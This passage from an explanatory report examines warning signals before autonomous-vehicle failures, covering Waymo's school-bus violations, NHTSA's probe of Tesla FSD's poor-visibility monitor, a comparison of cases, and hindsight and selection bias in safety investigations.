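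Most of the Waymo school bus violations that NHTSA counted came after the fix, but they may still have become less frequent, because the period after the fix was much longer than the roughly two months before it. For example, if there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 30 in the six months after, 60% would have come after it, but the rate would have fallen from 10 a month to 5. Only NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the real rates, because NHTSA's filing keeps the totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

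Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If that record is complete, it is good evidence of an improvement. The Austin school district recorded five new violations in the eight weeks to mid-January, a pace that would give about 12 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. Even if only half of those led to a citation, the chance of receiving none would be about 1 in 400.

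However, the improvement could have several causes. Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, and it may have changed its software, its instructions to remote workers or its routes near schools. The absence of citations is not enough to tell which of these helped. It is also evidence of improvement only if the district kept reviewing its videos and issuing tickets as before.

### Tesla's system in poor visibility

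Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. It uses cameras but no radar or lidar. When Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added a runtime monitor meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera images and to warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation of this monitor in October 2024, after four crash reports. In March 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The case now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026) and nine crashes, with one death and one injury.

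The alleged defect is that the monitor fails to detect degraded visibility and to warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have this defect. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the findings so far, which concern individual crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

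If the allegation is correct, the monitor can miss the same glare that hides a vehicle from the detector. Drivers would then get no warning, and a count of the monitor's alerts would not reveal the problem. Tesla would have to find such cases another way, for example by having people review video from drives towards a low sun.

Tesla also had difficulty counting the crashes. It told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing them uniformly, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. A fatal crash on 28 November 2023 was not reported to NHTSA until 27 June 2024. Tesla began work on an update to the monitor the next day.

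In July 2026, NHTSA demanded more data from Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked how often two versions of the monitor were right and wrong, which thresholds they used, how much time passed between the last alert and each crash, and how many miles were driven each month in each driving mode. With these figures, NHTSA could estimate the monitor's sensitivity, false-alarm rate and lead time, and relate the crashes to miles driven. Tesla had until 12 August to respond.

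NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less intrusive alert may annoy drivers less, especially if most alerts are false, but they may notice it later. Tesla could have tested this by measuring how quickly drivers took over with each version.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Signal before the serious event or recall | Who had it | What happened to it |
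|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Changing object labels; inattentive operators | Uber | In the recordings, but apparently uncounted |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Possibly wrong labels for minor collisions | Cruise | No earlier case of the full failure is known |
| Waymo, barriers | 16 collisions without injury | Waymo, and NHTSA in part | Counted; Waymo changed the software |
| Waymo, school buses | A rising rate of illegal passes | Waymo and the school district | Counted; Waymo changed the software but did not pause service |
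| Tesla, poor visibility | Degraded camera images without a timely alert | Tesla, as far as its cars recorded them | Partly undetected, and crashes hard to count |

No company in the table appears to have published a threshold at which it would have had to stop or restrict its cars. A simple threshold would have been enough for the school buses. A developer could treat any drive past an active stop arm as a breach of the claim that its cars remain stopped for school buses. It could restrict driving during bus hours after the second breach, and lift the restriction once the repaired software had handled an agreed number of encounters. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 still went wrong would require 3,000 encounters without a violation.

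All five cases involve cars. Aircraft and trains still use few learned components for tasks where an error could cause an accident, so there has been much less opportunity for such accidents.

The safety system for conventional aircraft software is more established, but it can also estimate a risk and fail to act in time. In October 2018, faulty sensor data caused the flight-control software of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew landed safely, but their report omitted important details, and the aircraft crashed the next day after the same thing happened. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

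### Hindsight and selection

Investigators can easily pick out the relevant signal once they know how an accident happened. Among Uber's 37 earlier incidents, the collision with the bent post looks significant because a test car later failed to avoid a person. Before Herzberg's death, an engineer might just as reasonably have focused on the far more common crashes in which other drivers hit the test cars.

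Hindsight also affects tests of a repair. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have detected Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune reported in 2019. But the engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid, so although the result shows that they had corrected that failure, it doesn't show that they would have found the next one. Even with hindsight, Tesla estimated that its own update might have affected only three of the nine crashes.

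Investigations also rarely report how often the same signal appeared without an accident following. The Tempe crash shows that labels changed repeatedly before one serious failure, but not how often they change in ordinary encounters. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a count of label changes would give useful warnings or mostly false alarms.

A company could get the missing figure from its own logs. For each serious failure, engineers would draw perhaps 100 uneventful encounters with similar light, speed and type of road user, and count the label changes in all of them. Medical researchers use the same design, called a case-control study, to find the causes of rare diseases. Engineers could identify a useless indicator with only a few accidents, because a signal that is common in uneventful encounters cannot be specific to failures.

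The cases that reach investigators are also unrepresentative. NHTSA opened the school-bus investigation because of media reports, and the Austin district could document the violations because its buses had cameras. A similar fault that nobody films may never become public. Outsiders also usually don't hear about cases where a rising indicator led engineers to a fault and they repaired it before anyone noticed. Public investigations therefore understate how often indicators work, and they cannot show how many faults remain undiscovered.
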